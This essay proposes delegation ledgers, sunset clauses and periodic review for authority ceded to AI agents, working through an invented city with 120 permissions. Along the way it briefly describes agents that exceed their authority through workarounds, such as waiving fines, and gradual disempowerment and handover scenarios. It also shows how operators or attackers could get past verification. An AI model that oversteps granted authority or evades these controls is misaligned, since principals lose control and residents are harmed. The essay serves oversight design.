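# Periodic review, sunset clauses and delegation ledgers for authority ceded to AI

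## Why grants approved one by one need to be added up

People can use delegation ledgers, sunset clauses and periodic review to keep control of authority they have handed to AI systems. A delegation ledger is a running record of every permission in force, including what it covers, who gave it, why, and when it ends. A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Periodic review means reconsidering a permission on a date fixed in advance, whether or not anything has gone wrong. All three are older than AI, and legislatures have long written sunset clauses into statutes. They matter for AI because people, firms and governments hand over decisions one at a time, so each approval can be reasonable even though nobody has judged their combined effect.

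### Principals, grants and standing permissions

The principal is the person or body whose authority an AI system exercises, and who can take that authority back. A grant is one act by which the principal lets an AI system decide or act on its behalf, within stated limits. A traveller who asks an assistant program to book a particular train makes a grant that ends when the program buys the ticket. If she tells the program to rebook her at any fare under $80 whenever the railway cancels a train, she gives a standing permission, which covers future cases without new approval. Sub-delegation happens when the program passes part of its authority to another system, such as a reseller's agent that is then allowed to spend her $80, and she may never learn that this second system exists.

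In an organisation, the person who approves a grant is usually not the principal. An office manager who lets an AI agent reorder supplies is delegating the firm's authority, which the firm can withdraw from both of them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegating a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It also describes a risk in sub-delegation. In organisation theory, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking them over. Today's AI agents have a wide one because they comply unless a request trips a safety rule. When one agent instructs a second and the second instructs a third, a small misreading of what the principal wanted can therefore pass down the whole chain without any agent questioning it.

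### A city with 120 permissions

In an invented city government, 14 managers approved 120 standing permissions for AI agents over two years. The permissions range from letting one agent sort incoming mail to letting another pay refunds, and they also cover answering parking queries, correcting residents' records, scheduling building inspections and sending reminders about late fees. The city, acting through its elected council, is the principal for all of them, and the managers use authority it has delegated to them.

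None of the managers acted rashly. Together they approved 120 grants across the city in two years, little more than one a week. The average manager approved eight or nine, or about one every three months. The approvals looked routine to each manager, and nobody's job included looking at all 120 together.

### Losing influence to systems that obey

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their societies through many small, voluntary replacements of people by machines. They argue this could happen even if no one misuses AI and no system breaks free of its makers, the two dangers that most writing on AI risk describes.

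Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. The paper argues that this is partly because people steer them explicitly, as when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Wages have taken around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a large society without it. The nearest case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue rather than taxes and so has less need to listen to its citizens.

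If AI takes over people's labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The harm also spreads between systems, since companies that gain from automation can spend the gains on shaping law and opinion. Attempts to fix these problems can backfire. A state that distributes AI-generated wealth to people who have lost their wages gains economic leverage over them, just when it no longer needs their taxes. Competition discourages anyone from holding back alone. Kulveit and colleagues see this path ending with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly with human extinction.

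Kulveit and colleagues hold that the drift can continue while every AI system does exactly what its instructions specify, so making each system obedient is not enough. This point is important for anyone who approves permissions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described something similar. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, he outlined three frightening futures. In the third, society comes to rely on AI that it cannot understand and veers off in a strange direction, without malice on anyone's part (Washington Times, 2025).

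The argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in this family of scenarios, noting that they all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that someone who had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would probably have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there is. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports the remark and his admission that he could be wrong. His observation is stronger evidence against fast versions of the argument than against slow ones. The extinction claim is the most speculative part, and the city doesn't need it to justify adding up its grants. The city has reason enough because, even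 with obedient agents and sensible approvals, it can cede a total amount of authority that nobody chose.

### What a separate approval leaves out

Some risks arise only when permissions are combined. Suppose one manager in a city government lets an agent update residents' bank details when they write in, and a manager in finance lets another agent pay refunds of up to $500 to the details on file. Each permission looks safe on its own, because a wrong entry in a record is easy to correct and the refund agent pays only to accounts already on file. Together, they let someone who forges a letter from a resident get a refund sent to their own account without any employee reviewing it. Neither manager could have found this risk on the approval form, because each form covers only one permission.

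The 120 permissions form 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs. If the 14 managers approved nearly equal numbers of permissions, only 456 pairs, about 6%, fall under a single manager, and the other 94% span two managers' areas. Most pairs are surely harmless, since mail sorting and parking queries, for example, have little to do with each other. But most of the harmful ones will be pairs that no single manager oversees. The count also leaves out harm that takes three or more permissions to produce.

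Supervision adds up in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can direct effectively, and ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. A city that approves agents one at a time will not notice when it passes that limit, because the request for one agent too many looks the same as the request before it. Fallback plans have this weakness as well. Thirty applications may each include a plan for staff to do the work by hand if the agent fails, and all thirty plans may rely on the same four people.

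Those four people also lose practice. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop training people for it before the takeover is complete, and the shortage of trained people then makes the takeover more necessary. Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the AI assistant Claude, gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. It argues that deskilling disempowers people only when they needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. City staff can forget how to sort mail by hand with little harm. But if the city's last experienced refunds clerk leaves, no one can tell whether the refund agent is paying the right people or take over the work, so the council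 would still have the right to end the agent's permission but no practical way to use it.

Another problem is that managers compare each request to widen a permission with the permission as it stands today. Say the refund agent's limit began at $100 and managers raised it by 25% eight times. Each increase was modest, but the limit is now about $596. A manager who would have refused to go from $100 to $600 in one step could have agreed to all eight increases, because each approval became the baseline for the next. Kulveit and colleagues connect their argument with Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog" account of AI risk, in which small harms accumulate unnoticed until some event causes the weakened system to collapse.

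### What people ask for and what they would endorse

An approval records the principal's stated intent, meaning what they asked for at the time, which may differ from their reflective intent, meaning what they would want after seeing the whole picture and thinking it over. The two rarely differ for a train ticket, but they can differ a good deal when someone delegates a judgement. Sharma and colleagues provide some of the little evidence on this difference.

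A study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude looked for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

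This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and the regrets are individual cases that don't show how common regret is. Sharma and colleagues allow that the higher ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, which would be a preference to respect rather than a mistake. People asking for help with a romance are also in a different position from managers approving software. Still, the study undermines the habit of treating satisfaction at the moment of delegating as proof that the delegation was wise. It also gives a reason to look at sequences of decisions. One instance may seem innocuous, but a person who acts on a distorted judgement makes the next decision in circumstances which that judgement has shaped. The argument resembles that of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers.

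The gap is even wider in the city. The managers' stated intent is spread across 120 separate grants, and the council has never seen the total, so it has no reflective intent about it.

### The dispute of November 2026

The city drifted into its handover, but in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about a handover that people would choose. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The argument compares AI to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. If AI can likewise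 be shown to cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over control begins to look irrational, or even unethical. Mills also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases, and at other times that people should stay in charge of many things even where they decide worse.

Executives elsewhere objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball, in a lecture later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), attacked the industry's belief that AI will end up running companies and governments. In his view, people believe this because it seems inevitable, not because they think it good. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the essayist Ruxandra Teslo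 doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent to its rule.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be a terrible idea, but that he has mixed views on letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He finds such automation "clearly desirable in many cases" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He would consider limits where it eliminates too many jobs, or where AI builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

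Not everyone accepted the reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover was a fair reading of what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders had written and said. Axios stood by its report. But Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, found the two camps closer than their rhetoric suggested, and Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that same month.

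If both camps mean what they say, they agree that AI may do tasks but may not govern. That limit is hard to enforce when the city approves permissions one at a time. Paying a refund, scheduling an inspection and chasing a late fee are all tasks. But agents that together decide whom the city pays, inspects, chases and answers are doing a fair part of its governing, even though no single permission mentions governing. A slogan about human control doesn't help the manager decide on permission number 121 either, because whether it goes too far depends on the other 120.

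### Why it takes all three instruments

A delegation ledger records what an AI system is allowed to do, unlike an action log, which records what it did. With a ledger, someone can compare the bank-details permission with the refund permission, or notice that thirty fallback plans rely on four people. But all 120 permissions stay in force whether or not anyone opens the ledger.

A grant with no end date continues if nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, it ends on a set date, which is called a lapse, unless someone entitled to renew it decides to do so. Used alone, though, sunset clauses send the 120 permissions back to the same 14 managers on 120 different dates. Each manager again sees one request at a time and compares it with a city in which the other 119 are already running.

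The judgement has to come from review, which should consider all the grants in force and their joint effect on what the principal can still decide. Reviewers need a ledger because otherwise they know only what departments remember to tell them, and grants need expiry dates because otherwise a department can ignore the reviewers' report and carry on. With all three in place, the council would see the bank-details permission and the refund permission together shortly before both expire, and neither would continue unless someone with the authority to renew it did so.

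## Recording each grant of authority

Reviewers rely on what a delegation ledger records, so each entry needs eight fields: the grantor, the system and its version, the decisions covered, the limits, the reason, the end date, the right to sub-delegate, and the fallback if the principal withdraws the grant. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a similar record for an organisation's security agents. Each row of a single table covers one workflow and gives the agent's level of autonomy, the person who answers for it and the date the grant expires. Zeltser wants software to enforce what the table records, and expects teams to widen an agent's autonomy as it earns trust.

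When managers widen an AI's authority, they should record the change in the ledger as a new grant and keep the old entry. If they overwrite it, a reviewer who sees a $500 refund limit can't tell whether the limit began at $500 or at $100.

### The eight fields

The grantor field should name the person who approved the grant, their post, and the rule that let them approve it. If that person has left, a reviewer can use the post to find whoever holds it now. The rule matters because managers can pass on only the authority they have. If the council lets the revenue manager approve refunds of up to $300, she cannot authorize an agent to pay $500, and a reviewer couldn't spot that mistake from her name alone.

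Suppliers often update AI models, and an update can change how an agent handles cases that the grantor tested. If the entry omits the version, the city may not be able to tell whether it is still running the system it approved. The entry should also note what the system can't do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician whose AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. But the agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks.

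The "decisions covered" field should list actions, such as paying a refund or correcting an address, because a goal can be read to permit actions nobody approved. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes agents that pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds that exceed the authority they received for the original task. For example, a city agent assigned to resolve refund complaints might settle one by waiving a parking fine when it can't pay a refund, even though nobody authorised it to waive fines. Soto argues that the surrounding system should decide whether the agent may take a new action, and should require fresh authorisation whenever the task changes materially. The system can do this only if someone has recorded which actions the original task included.

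The entry for an agent that approves refunds should limit the daily total as well as the size of each refund. If the only limit is $500 per refund, an agent that wrongly approves 40 refunds of that size in a day costs the city $20,000. The entry should also list the cases that the agent must hand to a person.

Without a recorded reason, a reviewer can check whether the agent works but not whether the city still needs it. "Efficiency" is a poor reason because it never stops applying. If the recorded reason is "to clear 2,600 waiting claims", anyone can check whether it still applies by looking up how many claims are waiting.

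Each entry should have an end date, because without one the grant continues until somebody remembers it. The field should hold a calendar date rather than a phrase like "until the project ends", so that a program can list every grant expiring in June.

If an entry doesn't mention sub-delegation, the supplier may assume it is allowed while the city assumes it is banned. The ledger will then undercount the systems that hold some of the city's authority. If each of the city's 120 agents passed work to two others, 240 systems would be missing from the ledger, and the city can't revoke authority from a system it doesn't know about. The field should therefore record either that the agent may not pass anything on, or what it may pass on and to which system, with a separate entry for each recipient.

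The fallback field should list the people who would take over and the hours they would need, so that reviewers can spot plans that rely on the same staff. If thirty plans each need a combined 12 hours a week from the same four people, they need 360 hours in total, but four people on a 38-hour week can supply only 152. The field should also record when these people last did the work, because a fallback that nobody has practised for two years may not work.

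### Two entries from the city

The bank-details permission and the refund permission from the invented city might look like this in its ledger.

| Field | Entry 41: bank details | Entry 87: refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grantor | Manager of resident records, under the council's delegation of 4 March 2025 to keep residents' records accurate | Revenue manager, under the council's delegation of 4 March 2025 to approve refunds of up to $500 |
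| System and version | Supplier A's correspondence agent, version 3.2, which reads typed letters well and handwriting badly | Supplier B's payments agent, version 1.8, which cannot see residents' letters |
| Decisions covered | Change the bank details on a resident's record when the resident asks in writing | Approve or refuse claims for overpaid fees, and pay approved claims to the account on record |
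| Limits | 60 changes a day; hands a clerk any request whose name or address differs from the record | $500 a claim and $8,000 a day; hands a clerk any second claim from a resident within 90 days |
| Reason | In 2025 staff took 11 working days to make a change, and payments went to closed accounts | A billing error in January 2026 left 2,600 claims waiting |
| End date | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
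| Right to sub-delegate | None | May pass identity checks to Supplier B's verification agent, which cannot pay anyone (entry 88) |
| Fallback if withdrawn | Clerks Osei and Lund, 15 hours a week; they last did this work in May 2026 | Clerks Osei and Lund, 20 hours a week; neither has paid a refund since 2024 |

A manager could defend either entry alone, but reading them together shows how a forged letter could divert a refund. The safeguard in entry 41 won't prevent this, because a forger can copy a resident's name and address from an envelope. The city could fix this by adding a limit to entry 87 that requires the refund agent to hand a clerk any claim from a resident whose bank details changed in the past 30 days.

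The end date of entry 87 also fits poorly with the reason given for the grant. If the average claim is $200, the daily limit allows 40 claims, and the agent can clear the backlog in 65 working days. The grant would then continue for months after the backlog was cleared, though the revenue manager may have a second reason for it, which she should write down.

Each entry runs to about 100 words. All 120 would come to some 12,000 words, which a councillor could read in about an hour.

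### The ledger and the action log

Entry 87 in the ledger lets the refund agent pay up to $500. A line in the action log might record that the agent paid a particular resident $212 at 10:14 on 3 September. If each of the 120 agents takes 200 actions a day, the log grows by 24,000 lines daily, while the ledger grows only when somebody makes a new grant.

Reviewers can't rebuild the ledger from the action log, because authority that an agent has never used doesn't appear in the log. The refund agent may have paid nothing above $300 all year and still have the authority to pay $500. The ledger doesn't show whether an agent kept to its limits. Each line in the log should therefore carry the number of the ledger entry that authorized it. The city can then look for actions with no matching entry, which suggest that an agent exceeded its authority, and for entries with no recent actions, which are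 candidates for withdrawal.

### OpenAI's scope record and shutdown timer

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, included a small record of this kind. OpenAI reasoned that an assistant can't ask for confirmation at every step of a long task, so the user and the assistant must first agree on a scope of autonomy. The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data opened), and when it must pause for approval. The assistant must keep to the scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, though it may ask for a wider one. This rule had "root" authority, the document's highest level, which neither developers nor users could override.

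OpenAI recommended that scopes take a "semi-structured format" so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit them. Its suggested ScopeOfAutonomy record has five fields: allowed_tools, latest_time, max_cost, tool_constraints and a free-text field called additional_details. Although the record was only a recommendation, OpenAI required every scope to carry a shutdown timer. When the timer expires, the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope, which amounts to a sunset clause for a single task.

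In the document's business trip example, a user asks the assistant to book flights from San Francisco to London for 15–18 March, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, all through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends back terms that include a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user had mentioned. The assistant drafted the limits of its own authority, and the user only had to agree. This is convenient and probably fine for a trip, but it shows how easily a grantor can approve terms they never thought about. OpenAI saw a related danger in scopes that are too narrow, because users who are constantly asked for confirmation may get used to approving everything.

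Five fields are enough for a task like this, where the user is the grantor and can book the hotel if the assistant stops. They are too few for the city, because the record has no separate fields for the grantor, the system's version, the reason or the fallback. Someone would have to put all of these in the free-text field, where software can't easily sort them.

The rules on sub-delegation are stricter. OpenAI prohibited assistants from spawning sub-agents without explicit authorisation, and required any sub-agents to work under the same scope and obey later changes to it, including requests to stop. However, "the same scope" is ambiguous about whether sub-agents share a budget. If an assistant with a $4,000 budget uses three sub-agents and each treats that figure as its own limit, together they could spend $12,000. A ledger entry should record the limit as a shared total.

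These rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully follow the document, so the passage does not prove that any product keeps such records.

OpenAI has since revised the text. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 that mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Two of the changes affect delegation. Under a new note, models should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which closes a loophole for sub-agents. The rule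 on controlling side effects moved down from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports other additions relevant to standing permissions. A model should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. In one new example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the payee's bank details have changed, which is almost exactly the limit missing from entry 87.

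Cornelißen mentions neither the ScopeOfAutonomy record nor the shutdown timer. This is weak evidence about whether they survived, because the article is mainly about memory. The similarity that Mowshowitz found makes survival plausible but doesn't establish it. Anyone can copy the record from the 2025 version, which OpenAI placed in the public domain. Before relying on the timer in a current product, readers should check the current text and then test the product.

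### Signed delegation credentials

A bank that receives a payment order from the city's refund agent can't see the city's ledger, so it needs another way to learn that the agent is acting for the city and may pay up to $500. South and colleagues propose that the agent carry a credential with a digital signature. A person makes the signature with a private key, a secret code that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the credential and whether it has been altered since.

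The process runs as follows.

1. The user creates a credential for one particular agent. It identifies the agent and its properties, lists what the agent may do and in which contexts, and includes some information about the user.
2. A signature ties the credential to the user's digital identity, which could be an email account or an account with an employer.
3. The agent presents the credential when it contacts a service or another agent.
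4. The service checks that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action.
5. The service carries out the action if all of this holds and refuses it otherwise.

Much of the technology for recording grants of authority already exists. South and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols used when someone lets an app read their calendar, to cover AI agents. They also outline a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules that an auditor can inspect.

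The main gain is that the service enforces the limit. A user can write a budget into an agent's instructions along with a credit card number, but the limit then holds only if the agent behaves reliably and resists attackers. South and colleagues prefer to store the card with the booking service, which would apply the limit itself. In the city's case, the bank would refuse a $700 refund even if someone had tricked the agent into ordering it.

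Credentials also help when two agents deal with each other. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim. If the agents can't verify each other, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims.

The city could issue each credential from its ledger entry, so that the two always match. But the bank would see only the credential for entry 87 and know nothing about entry 41, so it would correctly approve a $500 refund to an account that a forger had supplied.

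### Receipts written to a log before the agent acts

The operator, the company that builds and runs an agent, usually keeps the only record of what the user authorised. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes moving that record out of the operator's control. The operator first shows the user the instructions it plans to give the agent, along with the proposed scope, prohibitions and time window. The user reviews and signs them. The signed receipt then goes to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but is built to expose any change to old ones. The log adds a trusted timestamp and returns proof that it holds the receipt. The agent may act only after this proof arrives.

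The receipt also contains a hash of the operator's instructions, which is a short code computed from the text. If the operator later changes even one word, the new hash will not match the one the user signed.

Nelson requires the scope field to list pairs of operations and resources, such as "read" and "calendar", and does not allow ordinary language. The agent may do nothing outside the list. Before each action, the agent runs up to 15 checks, starting with whether the user has revoked the receipt, then the signature, the time window and the scope. Any failure stops the action. If the action is outside the scope, the agent may ask the user to sign a small additional receipt for that one action.

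Each entry in the action log includes the hash of the receipt that authorised the action, so the city can link actions to grants as it needs to. Nelson requires agents to log refusals as well, because a burst of unusual refused requests can be an early sign that an attacker is manipulating the agent. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle without detection. Someone could still cut off the end of the log or show different copies to different people, so Nelson recommends an independently monitored log to catch this.

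Two parts of the design match fields in a ledger entry. An optional field ties the receipt to a particular model, and if the supplier updates that model, the agent must stop until the user authorises it again. This is rigorous but takes a lot of work. If one supplier's model ran all 120 of the city's agents and changed every month, managers would have to sign 1,440 new receipts a year, and they would surely read few of them.

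The other part, on sub-delegation, requires a sub-agent's receipt to allow strictly less than its parent's, keep all the parent's prohibitions and fit inside the parent's time window. This is tighter than OpenAI's rule, which requires the same scope. But the test compares lists of actions, so it does not by itself cap the total that several sub-agents spend. The receipt also has no required field for the reason or the fallback, although an optional field for extra information could hold both.

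The proposal is far from being a standard. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its only author works at Authproof, which has an interest in its success because a hosted service for the protocol already exists under that name. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one expires on 15 December 2026.

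A valid signature proves that someone used a certain key to sign a certain text, but not that the signer read the text, understood it or had the authority to agree to it. Nelson tries to help with understanding by letting the agent first rehearse the task in a sandbox, without access to anything real, while software records every resource it tries to use. The user then sees a plain-language summary and signs only the parts they approve. This should produce more accurate scopes than guesswork, but it means the first draft of the agent's permissions is based on the agent's own behaviour. A manager who rehearsed the bank-details agent would get a correct summary of that agent but learn nothing about refunds.

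A receipt can also record a hash of the grantor's roles and entitlements, which would make it possible to detect that a manager had changed jobs. By default, though, such a change only triggers a request for new authorisation, and the agent keeps operating in the meantime.

A dishonest operator could also get around the hash of the instructions. The program that compares the hashes needs a copy of the operator's current instructions, and an operator who controls that program could give it the old text while giving the agent a new one. Protected hardware that measures what is running would make this harder, but Nelson leaves it optional.

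### Council registers in Australia

Local councils in Australia were recording delegated authority long before AI agents existed. Under Western Australia's Local Government Act 1995, a council can delegate many of its powers in writing to its chief executive, who can delegate them to employees. Employees cannot delegate them further, because the chief executive may not pass on the power to delegate. Any conditions the council set still bind the employee.

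Section 5.46 of the Act requires the chief executive to keep a register of these delegations. Whoever made a delegation must review it at least once every financial year. Anyone who uses a delegated power must also keep their own records, which under the regulations cover how and when they used it and which members of the public it directly affected. The law separates the ledger from the action log, and the city should do the same.

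Under section 5.45, a delegation that specifies no period lasts indefinitely. A council that skips its annual review breaches the Act, but nothing in section 5.46 ends the delegation. Western Australian councils have also had to report each year on whether they kept the register and carried out the reviews. They fill in these returns themselves, and a "yes" is little evidence that anyone examined the delegations carefully.

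In New South Wales, section 380 of the Local Government Act 1993 requires each council to review all its delegations during the first 12 months of each term of office. Terms normally last four years, so a council could go almost five years between reviews if it did one in the first month of a term and the next in the last permitted month of the following term. That would be far too slow for software that changes every few months. The rule has two advantages over the Western Australian one. A newly elected council, whose members may not have made the delegations, does the review, and it reviews all of them in the same year. Section 380 doesn't mention a register, but a council can hardly review all its delegations without a list of them.

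Both Acts assume that the delegate is a person or a body of people, which an AI agent is not. The Western Australian Act also lets a council or chief executive act through another person without a formal delegation, and the register then has no entry for that person. A council would probably treat an AI agent similarly, as a tool of the clerk who switched it on, so the register would list the clerk's power to approve refunds but not the agent that approves them.

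## Finding the delegations that were never recorded

A ledger holds only the grants that somebody wrote down, and AI systems can gain authority without anyone making a grant. An agent inherits whatever access comes with the account it runs under. If staff follow an advisory tool every time, the tool ends up making the decisions. A supplier's update can add powers that no manager approved. These changes can all happen without dishonesty, and they leave traces that the city can look for.

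### Access inherited from an account

Suppose Osei, one of the city's clerks, installs an AI assistant to draft replies to residents, and the assistant logs in as Osei. Osei is the fallback for both the bank-details agent and the refund agent, so Osei's account can change bank details and pay refunds. Now the assistant can do both, and a forger would have to trick one system instead of two. The ledger has no entry for the assistant.

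Coding assistants often work this way, under a programmer's identity and with all of the programmer's permissions. *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported measurements by BlueFlag Security. The average developer had not used 61% of their permissions, so an assistant can inherit access that its user has forgotten. Of the accounts that agents ran under, 68% had administrator rights. BlueFlag measured real permissions instead of asking for opinions, but it is a security vendor, and the organisations it measured may not be typical.

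The city can look for inherited access by listing the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that software uses to log in. The administrators of its payment, records and email systems can each export a list. Someone then notes who owns each credential, which program uses it, what it permits and when it was last used, and looks for a matching ledger entry. A credential may be an unrecorded grant if it has no entry or if it permits more than its entry allows, for example if the refund agent's token also lets it waive fines.

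The list will probably be long. In BlueFlag's data, 99% of access tokens for code repositories had no expiry date, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. Non-human identities outnumbered developers eight to one. BlueFlag counted every token as an identity and included ordinary bots and service accounts, so this ratio is not the number of AI agents per developer.

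A list of credentials won't reveal the assistant that logs in as Osei, because the credential belongs to a real clerk. To find it, the city has to check the software on staff computers and the apps connected to staff accounts, and look for unusual activity, such as an account editing records at three in the morning. The lasting fix is to give each agent its own account, with only the access listed in its ledger entry.

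### Advice that staff always follow

Suppose another tool recommends which residents should have a late fee waived, and a clerk has to confirm each recommendation. If the clerk confirms every one, the tool is deciding who gets a waiver, but nobody thinks of it as holding authority because the clerk officially makes the decision.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the human "in the loop" often reviews outputs only at the end, after choices about objectives and data have already shaped them. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. Neither quantifies the problem, but the city can measure it for its own tools.

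The city can look for unrecorded delegations by measuring the departure rate, the share of cases in which staff decide differently from a tool's advice. To calculate it, the city must store the advice separately from the final decision. If clerks depart from the late-fee tool's advice in 4 of 1,000 cases, the rate is 0.4%.

A low departure rate may simply mean that the advice is good. The city can check by giving clerks 200 of the same cases without the advice. Suppose they disagree with the tool in 12 of them, or 6%. At that rate, clerks would have disagreed with the tool in about 60 of the original 1,000 cases, but they did so in only 4, so seeing the advice probably changed the outcome in about 56. Some of those changes may be improvements, since the tool may detect things that a clerk misses, but the tool is still determining outcomes and the ledger should have an entry for it. If clerks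 working without the advice also disagreed in only 0.4% of cases, the low departure rate would not be evidence of a handover.

The city should collect several hundred cases before drawing conclusions, because staff who follow the advice in 50 cases out of 50 might still depart from it about 6% of the time in the long run.

### Powers added by an update

Santoro imagines a city that buys a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets. Early gains encourage officials to authorise an update that lets the system set its own intermediate objectives. Investment then drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, although no single decision is clearly wrong. Those officials approved the update, but when software runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can often change it without asking the customer.

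The remedy is to save a copy of each version's description and compare it with the last one. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that does this for government agencies' published statements about their use of AI, with a technique researchers had already applied to privacy policies. The city could save each agent's available actions, requested access, default settings and supplier's terms. A program can then highlight every difference.

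For example, suppose version 3.2 of the correspondence agent in entry 41 can change bank details, and version 3.3 can also change postal addresses. A forger could use this seemingly minor power to change a resident's address before changing the bank details, so that any letter confirming the new account would go to the forger. Comparing the two lists would show the new action, and the city could switch it off until somebody with the authority to grant it had considered it.

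The model may change while the list of actions stays the same, so the city should also run a fixed set of old cases, perhaps 100 letters, through both versions and look at every case where the results differ.

Ordinary office software needs the same checks. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists no AI uses beyond those in commercial products, such as Microsoft's M365 Copilot for sorting email and drafting documents. A product may gain an AI feature years after a city bought it, when no purchase prompts anyone to ask for approval.

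### The US federal inventory

Governments have kept public registers of their AI for several years. These registers list tools rather than grants of authority, but they show how hard it is to compile a complete list.

US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, including tools still in development and tools they have retired. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and basic or applied research is generally exempt unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency itself. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

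Even the growth rate is uncertain. GovExec reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. It also counts only 41 agencies with uses to report. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which is more than a quarter of the government-wide increase on Brookings' figures. NASA told FedScoop that its use had not changed much and that it had begun listing research uses. The number of entries can therefore rise steeply while the authority ceded to AI stays about the same.

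Brookings also found gaps in the inventory. Agencies report on themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include. It leaves out AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Some entries have no permanent identifier, so nobody can reliably track those tools from year to year. More than 85% of the deployed tools that agencies label "high-impact" lacked some of the required risk-management information.

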